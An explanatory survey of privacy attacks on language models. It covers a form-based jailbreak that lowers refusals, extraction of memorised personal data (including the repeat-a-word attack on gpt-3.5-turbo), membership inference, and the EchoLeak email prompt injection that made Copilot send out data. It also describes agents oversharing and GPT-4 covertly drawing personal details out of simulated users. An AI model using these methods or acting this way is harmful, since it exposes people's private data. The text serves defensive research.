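Shaib and colleagues found that models can also associate a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb, with a subject area. In their main example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

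Their experiments come close to the two-step test. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern, and then varied the wording. The largest model scored 94 per cent with the original wording, 93 per cent when antonyms replaced the key words, and 40 per cent with a pattern from another subject. It scored only 13 per cent with random words in the right pattern, so the pattern alone was rarely enough, and the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

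They also put a phrase from the training data, which had asked for step-by-step reasoning, in front of 1,000 harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The phrase came from a part of the data without refusals. They then changed its words or its pattern:

| Text in front of the request | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Original phrase | 2.5% |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 35.7% |
| Opposite words, same pattern | 19.5% |
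| Random words, same pattern | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | 34.9% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the attack's effect, so the attack is form-based. But the pattern cannot be the whole explanation, because substituting synonyms kept the pattern and removed slightly more of the effect than paraphrasing did. The model apparently also reacted to the exact words in its training data. A drop in refusals does not show how many answers were harmful. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know what those models were trained on.

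Neither Klerings and colleagues nor Shaib and colleagues measured the disclosure of personal data. Their models were trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas the shop's chatbot may protect an address only because of an instruction in its system prompt. Neither study tested whether a conditional question would get the address more often than a command would.

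## Personal data memorised in training

The shop can deny its chatbot access to the address table, but the model may have learned a customer's address from a web page before the shop began using it. In an extraction attack, somebody queries a model to recover data from its training text.

### Why a model memorises

Developers train a model by lowering its loss, which for a text of n tokens is

−Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

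The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. For most text, it can do this by learning general patterns. After the words "my phone number is", general patterns predict that digits will follow, but not which ones. The model can predict the right digits only by storing them. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model with the lowest possible loss would memorise what follows every passage in its training text. Real models memorise only a small part, and what they memorise depends mainly on how often a passage is repeated, the size of the model and the context.

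Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured the effect of repetition on memorisation with the Enron emails, about half a million messages from an American energy company, released after the company collapsed. The emails are in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Seven open models together reproduced 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred only once in the training data, and 1,191 (26.9 per cent) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address in an email signature can easily occur that often, because every reply copies it.

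Larger models also memorise more. The Pythia models differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. In the same study, a model with 160 million parameters reproduced 6 real addresses per run, and one with 1.4 billion reproduced 263.

The context matters because the model stores an email address as part of a sequence. A long or unusual passage may have only one continuation in the training data, whereas "my email is" has thousands.

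### Continuing a text and asking by name

Suppose an old forum post in a model's training data ends with Anna Weber's name and address. An attacker could give the model the post up to the address and let it continue, or he could ask for Anna Weber's address. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to separate these two routes. In its terms, a model has memorised an item if some passage from the training data makes it produce that item when it always picks the most probable token. The model can associate the item with its owner if an attacker without access to the training data can get the item with a prompt of his own, usually one containing the owner's name.

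They tested both routes on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out the company's own addresses, because these followed an obvious pattern of first name and last name. These are the results for the largest model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters:

| What the attacker supplies | Correct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
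| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name, in an imitation of a quoted email's header | 40 | 1.24% |

The first route recovers more because the model has learned a sequence of tokens rather than a record with separate fields for name and address. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation with two versions of the email header. Both contained the name and the characters that normally come just before an address, but only one included the line that email programs put above a quoted message. The version with that line recovered 40 addresses, and the other recovered none. If the model had linked names to addresses, the extra line should have made little difference.

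An attacker who also knows where somebody works can guess their email address much more accurately. The model got 37.06 per cent of addresses right when it was given the domain and five example addresses from it. But a simple program that applied common patterns to the same information got 46.85 per cent right, so the attacker gains nothing by using the model.

The first route has limited use against a chosen person, because someone who has the text before an address can usually read the address too. It is more useful for estimating how much a model has stored and might reveal by accident. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models were relatively safe against targeted attacks, but warned that larger ones might not be.

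### Extraction from GPT-2

An attacker who does not care whose data he gets needs neither a name nor the original text. Carlini and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's GPT-2. Many researchers had expected large models to be safe, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, in which a model predicts its training text much better than new text. GPT-2's loss was only about 10 per cent lower on its training text. An average can hide individual passages, however, and the attack looked for those:

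1. The researchers had GPT-2 generate a large number of texts.
2. They compared how probable each text was according to GPT-2 with a second estimate, for example from another language model.
3. They kept the texts to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with that estimate.
4. They searched for these texts on the web, and GPT-2's developers checked them against the training data.

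The comparison in the second step removes ordinary sentences, because every model assigns them a high probability. A particular person's fax number should have a high probability only under a model that was trained on it.

Of 1,800 candidate outputs, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. Among these, 46 contained people's names and 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The model had memorised some passages that occurred in only one training document.

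All this information was already on the web. The person with the fax number had published it as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can still violate that person's privacy by repeating the details in a different setting, such as a conversation with a stranger.

### What the attacker already knows

Many companies train an existing model further on their own documents, which may never have been public. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, imitated this by training versions of GPT-2 on court cases, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They defined three attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows:

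- In extraction, he can only query the model, and he tries to recover as much of the PII in its training data as possible.
- In reconstruction, he has a sentence from the training data with the PII removed, and he tries to fill a gap.
- In inference, he also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

Recall, |C ∩ C′| / |C|, measures the share of personally identifiable information (PII) in the training data that an attacker extracts, where C is the set of PII in the training data and C′ is the attacker's list. From GPT-2 Large trained on court cases, the attacker recovered 23 per cent of the PII, and about 30 per cent of the items on the list were in the training data.

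To reconstruct a missing item, the attacker first uses a public model to fill any other gaps in the sentence. The target model then generates 64 candidates for the item, and the attacker keeps the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. This recovered 18 per cent of the names, compared with 6 per cent for an older method that used only the text before the gap. When given 100 candidates to choose from, the attacker picked the right one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. A company that publishes court records with the names blacked out could therefore expose some of the names by also offering a model trained on the originals.

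Lukas and colleagues excluded anything that GPT-2 could produce before the extra training, as well as names that it could guess from the sentence, such as one that appears in the address of the person's homepage. What remained must have come from the new documents.

### Endless repetition

By 2023, estimates of how much training data models had memorised differed widely. When researchers gave models real passages from the training data, the models could continue about 1 per cent of the data word for word. Attacks without such passages had recovered only about 0.00001 per cent of GPT-2's training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that these attacks had recovered much more than researchers could confirm by checking the outputs by hand. The team gave nine open models short random snippets of Wikipedia,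 generated a billion tokens with each, and used a program to find stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different stretches of this kind.

The same method found almost nothing in gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. After its chat training, the model no longer continued a snippet of text as a web page would. Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking it to repeat a word endlessly. The model eventually switched to ordinary web text, some of it copied from its training data. It copied training data 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages and estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many.

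This attack is closer to a form-based attack than to a semantic one. The attacker gives the model no pretext for disclosing anything, and the prompt contains no request for personal data that a filter could detect. The long run of identical words seems to make the model depart from the style it learned in chat training. The model reproduces any personal data in the text it copies, but the attacker cannot choose whose data appears. The ten thousand passages include text of every kind, so their number does not show how many people the attack exposed.

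OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. This comparison can prove that a passage is a copy, but it misses copies of anything outside that collection. The attack did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried. They reported the attack to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

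### Plausible and verified addresses

A model that writes an email address may have invented it. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore counted a leak as verified only if the address or phone number appeared in the Enron emails that the models had seen in training. They collected 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails. They then tested seven models with three kinds of prompt, with 5,000 prompts per run.

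One kind of prompt was a blank email header with empty lines for the sender, recipient and subject. It contained no names and no text from a real message. Given 5,000 of these headers, GPT-J-6B produced 374 different real email addresses, averaged over three runs. Prompts taken from the opening words of real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. The blank header probably works because the emails in the training data begin in much the same way.

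Direct requests did worse. Prompts that led up to an address with a phrase such as "please send an email to" produced 114 real addresses from GPT-J-6B. The smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B produced 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses, of which only 27 were verified, and 939 apparent phone numbers, of which 15 were verified. Counting every string in the right format would have overstated this model's verified leaks about sixtyfold.

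The verified count can be too low because it omits real addresses from other parts of the training data. It can also include correct guesses, which the model may have made by combining a common name with the company's usual address format. Makhlouf and colleagues count these guesses as leaks because the model still outputs a real person's address.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, consider this distinction crucial and argue that earlier studies mistook guessing for memory. They measure how much of an item the prompt already gives away:

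c = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the item / length of the item.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each address, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, or 1.08 per cent. The researchers also measured the overlap between the prompt and the personal data that followed it. For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that matches the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9. The average overlap was 0.90 for the reproduced addresses and 0.50 for the rest. Where it was below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. When the researchers supplied only details such as the owner's name, about 80 per cent of the addresses recovered were at Gmail, and most followed a common pattern such as first name and last name. The models could also complete addresses they had never seen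 if the prompt contained enough clues.

This is good evidence that many reported leaks were guesses, but the test also excludes some data that was memorised. People often build their email addresses from their names, so a memorised address will often overlap with a prompt that contains the name. Hints in the prompt also cannot explain the results with blank headers, which contained no names. Repetition may explain part of the disagreement, because some addresses appear dozens of times in the Enron emails.

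Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of addresses and phone numbers without naming anybody. About 0.3 per cent of the largest model's answers were real. This amounted to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers, though the researchers call the rate negligible. Some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance, because a model that writes enough numbers will eventually produce one that exists.

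### The same passage in another language

If a model stores personal data as part of a sequence of words, changing the words should stop the model from leaking the data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested this with English web pages from the Pile. They took the 200 tokens before each of 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and had a language model translate them closely into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They searched the web for a sample of 600 translations and found no copies, so the tested models had probably never seen them.

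In English, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 442 of the email addresses, or 9.4 per cent. This is close to the 8.80 per cent that Huang and colleagues had found for the same model on the Enron emails. The table shows how many items each model leaked from the French translations, as a percentage of its leaks in English:

| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
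| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.8% | 59.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% | 64.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | 41.8% | 16.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 34.0% | 15.8% | 1.6% |

Llama and Qwen are multilingual models, while the other two were trained mainly on English. Leaks therefore still occur after a close translation, especially in multilingual models, and an operator who tests only in English may miss them.

Paraphrasing reduced leakage more than translation did. When the researchers reworded the English passages freely and changed the order of the names, the number of leaked handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of its original level. With paraphrases in the other languages, it fell to about a tenth. By the two-step test for form and meaning, extraction depends partly on form and partly on meaning. It still works after a complete change of vocabulary if the passage keeps its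 structure and details, but it mostly fails if only the topic and general meaning remain.

Nazare and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations that the languages share in the model's middle layers. In those layers, a close translation usually resembled the original more than an English paraphrase did, although German phone numbers were an exception. Hints in the prompt may also contribute, since a translation leaves names, web addresses and numbers unchanged. The researchers note that Twitter handles often appear near matching usernames. Handles transferred best and phone numbers, which a name does not help to predict, transferred worst, as one would expect if some of the leaks were guesses of the kind Luo and colleagues describe.

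These three studies from 2026 tested extraction only on open models, the newest of which date from 2024. Their leak rates are weak evidence about the commercial models of 2025 and 2026, which are larger and have had much more training in how to respond. Leaks from commercial models are also harder for outsiders to verify when the developers keep the training data secret. Even for Llama and Qwen, Nazare and colleagues could only infer from the leaks that some of the pages were in the training data.

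### Removing personal data before training

A model cannot memorise personal data that is not in its training data, so developers can scrub the data before training. Scrubbing software replaces names, addresses and similar items with placeholders, but it misses some. Lukas and colleagues cite a result on medical records in which it found 97 per cent of names but only 80 per cent of care unit numbers. It also misses descriptions that identify somebody without naming them, such as a detailed account of a person's appearance.

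They compared scrubbing with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training example. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII recovered by extraction | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right choice from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
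| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The zeros for scrubbing probably understate the leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the data and to look for leaks. Any name the software missed would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results.

Developers can also remove duplicates from the training data, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this substantially reduced the amount of memorised text, but Nasr and colleagues found no benefit when they compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicates. The larger model produced about 1.28 million different memorised stretches of text when trained with duplicates and 1.31 million when trained without them.

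Removing duplicate documents does not help with an address that occurs in many different documents, such as one in an email signature. A program could instead limit how often each address occurs. In Makhlouf and colleagues' data, the 20 per cent of addresses that occurred at least 14 times accounted for 83 per cent of those recovered. A limit would not protect everyone, because GPT-2 memorised some passages from a single document.

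### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, such as one email. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

In words, adding or removing one email can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is close to 0, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without the email, so an attacker can learn very little about the email from the model. To achieve this, the training software limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise.

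Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, similar to the values in products from Apple and Google. The factor e⁸ is about 2,981, so an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 without the email could have a probability of almost 30 per cent with it. This formal guarantee is weak, but the protection they measured was much better. Extraction from the court cases fell from 23 to 3 per cent. Models with this defence never leaked an item that occurred only once in the training data, whereas undefended models sometimes did. On the Enron emails, the protected model leaked no real phone numbers but still produced some email addresses, which tend to resemble their owners' names.

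The guarantee protects the person who contributed a record better than the people the record describes. Suppose twelve colleagues each write an email that mentions Jane's illness. Removing one email changes little, because the model can learn the same fact from the other eleven. For all twelve together, the factor in the guarantee grows from e⁸ to e⁹⁶, which is too large to be a practical limit. Developers could choose a much smaller ε to protect groups, but they rarely know in advance how large the groups are, and the extra noise would make the model worse. Even at ε = 8, perplexity on the court cases rose from 9 to 14.

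### Removing a fact from a trained model

Retraining a model without one person's data is expensive. Model editing and unlearning instead change the weights so that the model no longer produces a particular item. The developer needs to know which items to remove, and extraction attacks can supply a list. Luo and colleagues criticise two editing studies, by Venditti and colleagues and by Ruzzetti and colleagues, for not checking whether the listed items were memorised. If a model predicted an address from its owner's name rather than memorising it, there is no stored copy to remove.

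A deletion may also work only in the language the developer tested. Nazare and colleagues cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which facts deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. They suggest that editing may leave the representation in the middle layers unchanged, but they have not tested this.

Somebody who has a model's weights can change its activations directly. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found activation directions that make a model more likely to produce PII, whatever the prompt. They used only text that the model had generated, without any training data or real PII. They suggest that developers could use the same directions to reduce leaks.

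### Refusals and output filters

Refusal training does not remove memorised text from the weights. Before Nasr and colleagues found the repetition attack, gpt-3.5-turbo appeared to be 50 times more private than any earlier model. With the attack, it produced training text three times as often as a model without chat training. A low leak rate in ordinary conversation may therefore mean only that the tester has not found the right prompt.

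An output filter works outside the model. The simplest kind blocks any answer that contains a long enough word-for-word copy of the training data. Ippolito and colleagues showed that such a filter can miss copies in a different style. For example, a user might ask for the text in capital letters, or for an email address with the symbols spelled out as words. The user could still understand the answer, but the filter could miss it because the characters no longer match the training data.

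Developers can make the comparison less strict by ignoring capitals and spaces and comparing only the digits of phone numbers. This catches more copies but still misses a phone number written out in words. Blocking can also reveal information. An attacker with a list of plausible phone numbers could ask the model to repeat each one. If the filter blocked only numbers from the training data, the attacker would learn which ones were real.

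## Personal data in the context, and personal data inferred

Scrubbing the training data does not protect the shop's customer if the operator puts her address in the context with every question about her order. Operators often put personal data into the context without meaning to. A system prompt may contain the name and number of the manager on duty, and retrieved passages may come from contracts, complaints and personnel files. An assistant connected to a mailbox reads emails from people who don't know it exists. Many services also save short notes about a user after one conversation, called memories, and insert them into later ones. Within a conversation, the user's earlier messages stay in the context too.

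A database can check a visitor's permission to read each row, but the context window has no such check. Unless a filter blocks the answer, whether personal data is disclosed depends on the model's judgement of who may see it.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers usually analyse this judgement with contextual integrity, a theory that the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Every social setting, such as medicine, banking or family life, has norms about who may share what information with whom. A flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient's medical data may go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer, even though the data is equally sensitive in both cases.

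The theory describes a flow by five parameters:

- the data subject, the person whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, under compulsion or for sale.

A change in any of them can make a proper flow improper. The shop may give a customer's address to the courier who carries her parcel, on the understanding that he will use it only for the delivery. If he keeps the address and sends her a birthday card, only the transmission principle has changed, but most customers would object.

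The false courier lied about who would receive the address, so even a model that understood the norms perfectly would have given it to him. Tests of a model's judgement are therefore most informative about accidental disclosure, in which the model has the facts right and still shares too much.

### Secrets in stories and meetings

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of this kind with four levels of difficulty. At the first level, a model rates how sensitive people would find ten types of information, such as a social security number. At the second, it judges 98 short descriptions of information flows, each combining a type of information, an actor who collects it and a use.

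The third level consists of 270 invented stories. In each, X confides a secret to Y, and Y later has a reason to pass it on to Z, for example to comfort somebody with the same rare disease. The model has to write what Y should say. At the fourth level, the model summarises 20 invented meetings. In each, three colleagues discuss a fourth colleague's secret, such as a health problem, and also mention something everybody needs to know, such as how little funding is left. The fourth colleague then joins the meeting, and the summary will go to everyone present. In both tasks, the researchers told the model to respect privacy.

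| Result | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: wrong answer when asked directly whether Y may share the secret | 6% | 4% |
| Stories: reply reveals the secret at least once in ten runs | 22% | 93% |
| Meetings: summary reveals the secret, average of ten runs | 39% | 57% |
| Meetings: summary reveals the secret at least once in ten runs | 80% | 85% |
| Meetings: summary omits what everybody needs to know | 10% | 27% |

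ChatGPT nearly always answered the direct question correctly but then broke the rule when it wrote the reply. Mireshghallah and colleagues read its reasoning for the stories in which it revealed the secret. In 51 per cent of them, it wrote that privacy mattered. In another 38 per cent, it wrote as if Z already knew the secret. Telling the models to work step by step slightly increased leaks in the summaries, to 40 and 61 per cent.

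According to the paper's abstract, the models revealed information where people would not, but the researchers collected human answers only for the stories, not for the meetings. For 261 of the 270 stories, most participants preferred the reply that kept the secret. The human answers varied so little that the correlation of 0.10 between GPT-4 and people on the stories is hard to interpret. The leak rates are better evidence, though they are now historical, since both models date from 2023.

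*Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticizes how researchers have used Nissenbaum's theory. ConfAIde's short descriptions partly support this criticism, because they vary only three factors and omit others, such as whether the person agreed to the data being collected.

### Agents that pass on too much

An agent decides what to read as well as what to write. AgentDAM, a benchmark from 2025, gave web agents tasks on realistic websites, with sensitive data in the task descriptions. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM counted any use of this data as a leak, regardless of who received it. This is a poor measure under Nissenbaum's theory, because whether it is appropriate to share a fact can depend on who receives it.

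Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, specify the recipients. Their benchmark has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including email, calendars and shared documents. For each protected item it records

(s, t, d, v, R),

where s is the person concerned, t the type of information, d a description, v the actual value and R the set of people who must not receive it. To choose the items, the researchers had a language model judge each candidate from three standpoints: somebody strict about privacy, somebody pragmatic and somebody largely unconcerned. They kept only items that all three would withhold. They also had a model check each item against the text of a law or privacy policy, and confirm that the agent could complete the task without it. These steps should leave mostly clear cases, although three standpoints played by one model are weaker evidence than three people.

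In one task, a human resources employee asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes sensitive details from it that nobody had asked for.

The researchers tested 12 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Repeating each task five times raised the share by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's share could differ by more than 10 points between agent programs, so leaks depend on the software as well as the model.

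The type of information made a large difference:

| Type of information | Average leak rate |
|---|---|
| Credit card information | 17.1% |
| Social security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

Agents protected data with a recognisable format much better than data that is sensitive only in context. A booking, for example, can cause harm if a stranger uses it to work out when a house will be empty.

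These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. None of the instructions asked for a protected item. People do give instructions like these at work, but not in every task. Each task also contains about three protected items on average, which gives an agent several chances to leak one.

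### Memories that outlast their purpose

A fact in an email matters mainly for tasks that involve that email, whereas a stored memory can turn up in any later task. CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and other colleagues, tests this with invented user profiles. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the model holds a set of facts about a user and has to carry out tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each pair of fact and task, a label shows whether the fact belongs in that task. The user's income may belong in a loan application, but his medical history does not.

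On the strongest models in the original study, up to 69 per cent of attributes leaked into a task where they did not belong, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *It Takes Two* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, through a growing series of tasks and counted the attributes that had leaked at least once. After 48 tasks the share was about 26 per cent. If every task carried the same independent risk, a risk of only 0.6 per cent per task would be enough to produce this figure, because

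1 − (1 − 0.006)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.25.

A leak rate that looks negligible in one task can therefore become serious for somebody who uses an assistant every day.

Training can improve the model's judgement. In the same experiment, a version trained to distinguish proper from improper disclosures stayed below 5 per cent. But training for other purposes can damage that judgement. *Privacy Collapse* reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen even when the training examples contain nothing harmful.

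### Finding out whether a document is in a collection

In a membership inference attack, an attacker learns something from a retrieval system without obtaining a new document, by finding out whether its collection contains a document he already has. For example, if he has a copy of somebody's medical letter and can show that it is in an addiction clinic's collection, he has learned that the person is a patient there.

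Makhlouf and colleagues tested a version that works in three steps:

1. The attacker splits the document in two and sends the first part to the system as a question.
2. If the document is in the collection, the retrieval software will probably find it, and the model's answer will resemble the second part. Otherwise the model has to answer from what it learned in training.
3. A small classifier decides between the two cases. It uses the number of short word sequences that the answer shares with the document, and the perplexity of the answer.

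The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a document in the collection than to one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With Llama-2-7B, the AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.895 across four collections of questions and answers. The attack did worst on the trivia collection, where the model may already have known many of the answers.

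Changing the language model, the search software or the wording of the question had smaller effects. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the AUC for what should have been the same standard set-up ranged from 0.620 to 0.690 across experiments. All four collections are public and contain no private files, so the results show that the attack can work but not how well it would work against a clinic.

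### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found a flaw, EchoLeak, that exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot to indirect prompt injection. Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents for an employee. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside attacker sent the organisation an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, collected other data that the employee could read, and encoded this data in a request that the attacker could observe.

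The employee did not have to click on anything, which is why *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real "zero-click" prompt injection against a product in use. In February 2024, a researcher reported an earlier flaw in the same product. That attack also began with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, but according to *Trust No AI* (2024), the user then had to click on a link that carried the stolen data in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

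Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. In August 2025, OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. ShadowLeak was harder to notice because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or their company's network logs.

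EchoLeak and the employee email that OpenAI published differ mainly in how the data got out. In both cases, the assistant's user was entitled to read the data, and the only problem was who received it.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Sometimes a model discloses a fact that appears in neither its context nor its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about a nasty junction where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

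To measure how often such guesses succeed, the researchers collected 5,814 public comments by 520 Reddit users. They read the comments themselves and labelled each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income where they could. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of, and asked nine models for the same attributes.

GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5 per cent of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2 per cent. The first guess matched 97.8 per cent of the labels for sex, 86.2 per cent for location and 62.5 per cent for income. The researchers estimate that a person would take 240 times as long to do the same work and cost 100 times as much. At the model's speed and price, an attacker can profile everybody on a forum instead of a few chosen people.

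Some of these results involve no inference. The researchers graded each label from 1 to 5 by how hard it was to find, and about a quarter of all labels were at level 1, where a writer might mention having a master's degree. In an invented level 5 example, modelled on the real comments, the writer mentions a baptism and ancient ruins, half of which are in the British Museum, and the correct answer is Athens.

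The labels are also the researchers' own guesses from the same comments, made with the help of the forum names and, for difficult cases, a search engine. GPT-4's accuracy therefore measures how often it agreed with careful human readers. If a writer had lied about his age and the researchers had believed him, GPT-4 would have been marked correct for giving the false age. When two researchers labelled the same users, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7 per cent of those 222.

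A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out missing clues. In 224 simulated conversations, GPT-4 played a friendly companion with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and location. Another copy played the user and was instructed not to reveal them. The companion guessed right 59.2 per cent of the time. A model may be unusually good at interpreting hints from a copy of itself, so this is weak evidence about real users.

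Makhlouf and colleagues later tested ten open models on 525 invented comments that Staab and colleagues had published in place of the real ones. Larger models usually did better within a family, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B, and Llama-2-13B did worse than several smaller models. Models trained on more text also tended to do better, but those models differed in other ways.

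### Where pattern-based redaction stops

A company that wants to use an outside model can redact personal data from its employees' messages before sending them. Standard tools recognise email addresses by their form and use a small trained classifier to find names and places. Like the software that scrubs training data, they miss identifying descriptions such as "the only paediatric surgeon in the village".

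Staab and colleagues tested this kind of tool on the Reddit comments. It replaced every place, person, organisation, date, age and number that it detected with asterisks, even where it was unsure. GPT-4 still guessed 55 per cent of the locations, down from 86. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty for the five attributes that the tool was supposed to remove:

| Difficulty for a human reader | Original comments | After redaction |
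|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction worked best where the writer had more or less stated the fact. At level 4, human readers often had to look something up, such as a local drink or event, and the tool could remove some of those names. The last row has only 13 labels, so the difference there amounts to one answer.

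Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, replace the pattern search with a language model that rewrites the message. They take their standard from British data protection practice: could a competent person with the internet, public records and AI tools work out who this is? Their gateway tries to change the message p as little as possible, provided that at least five people could fit the new version p′:

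minimise Δ(p, p′) subject to k(p′) ≥ 5,

where Δ is the change in meaning and k is the number of people who fit. The model follows written rules based on European data protection law and German law on trade secrets. It first deletes sensitive details that the request does not need. It then replaces names with invented ones, makes specific descriptions more general, and blacks out whatever still identifies somebody. For one student, "TU Berlin" became "a German technical university" and a final grade of 1.2 became "a very good final grade". The surgeon might become "a doctor in a rural area".

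They compared the gateway with Microsoft's redaction tool Presidio on 127 messages. Human readers judged how much worse an outside model's answers became.

| Measure | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit personal identifiers removed | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets evident only from context removed | 89.9% | 3.1% |
| Answers severely worse, all 127 messages | 18.1% | 22.0% |
| Answers severely worse, 25 invented messages full of personal data | 28.0% | 16.0% |
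| Answers severely worse, 27 difficult messages | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| Average delay | 14.24 s | 0.03 s |

The gap is widest for trade secrets, which Presidio was not built to find. For personal data, the gateway's hardest test was the set of 27 difficult messages, where it removed 81.6 per cent of it. All its failures there were long requests for career advice, in which the combination of education, publications and speciality might identify the writer. Two human experts did not always agree on whether these details were identifying.

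Both tools damaged some messages. Presidio removed the word "Russians" from a question about medieval history, which made it unanswerable. The gateway changed a program's name in a request for technical help but kept the error code, which meant nothing without the original name.

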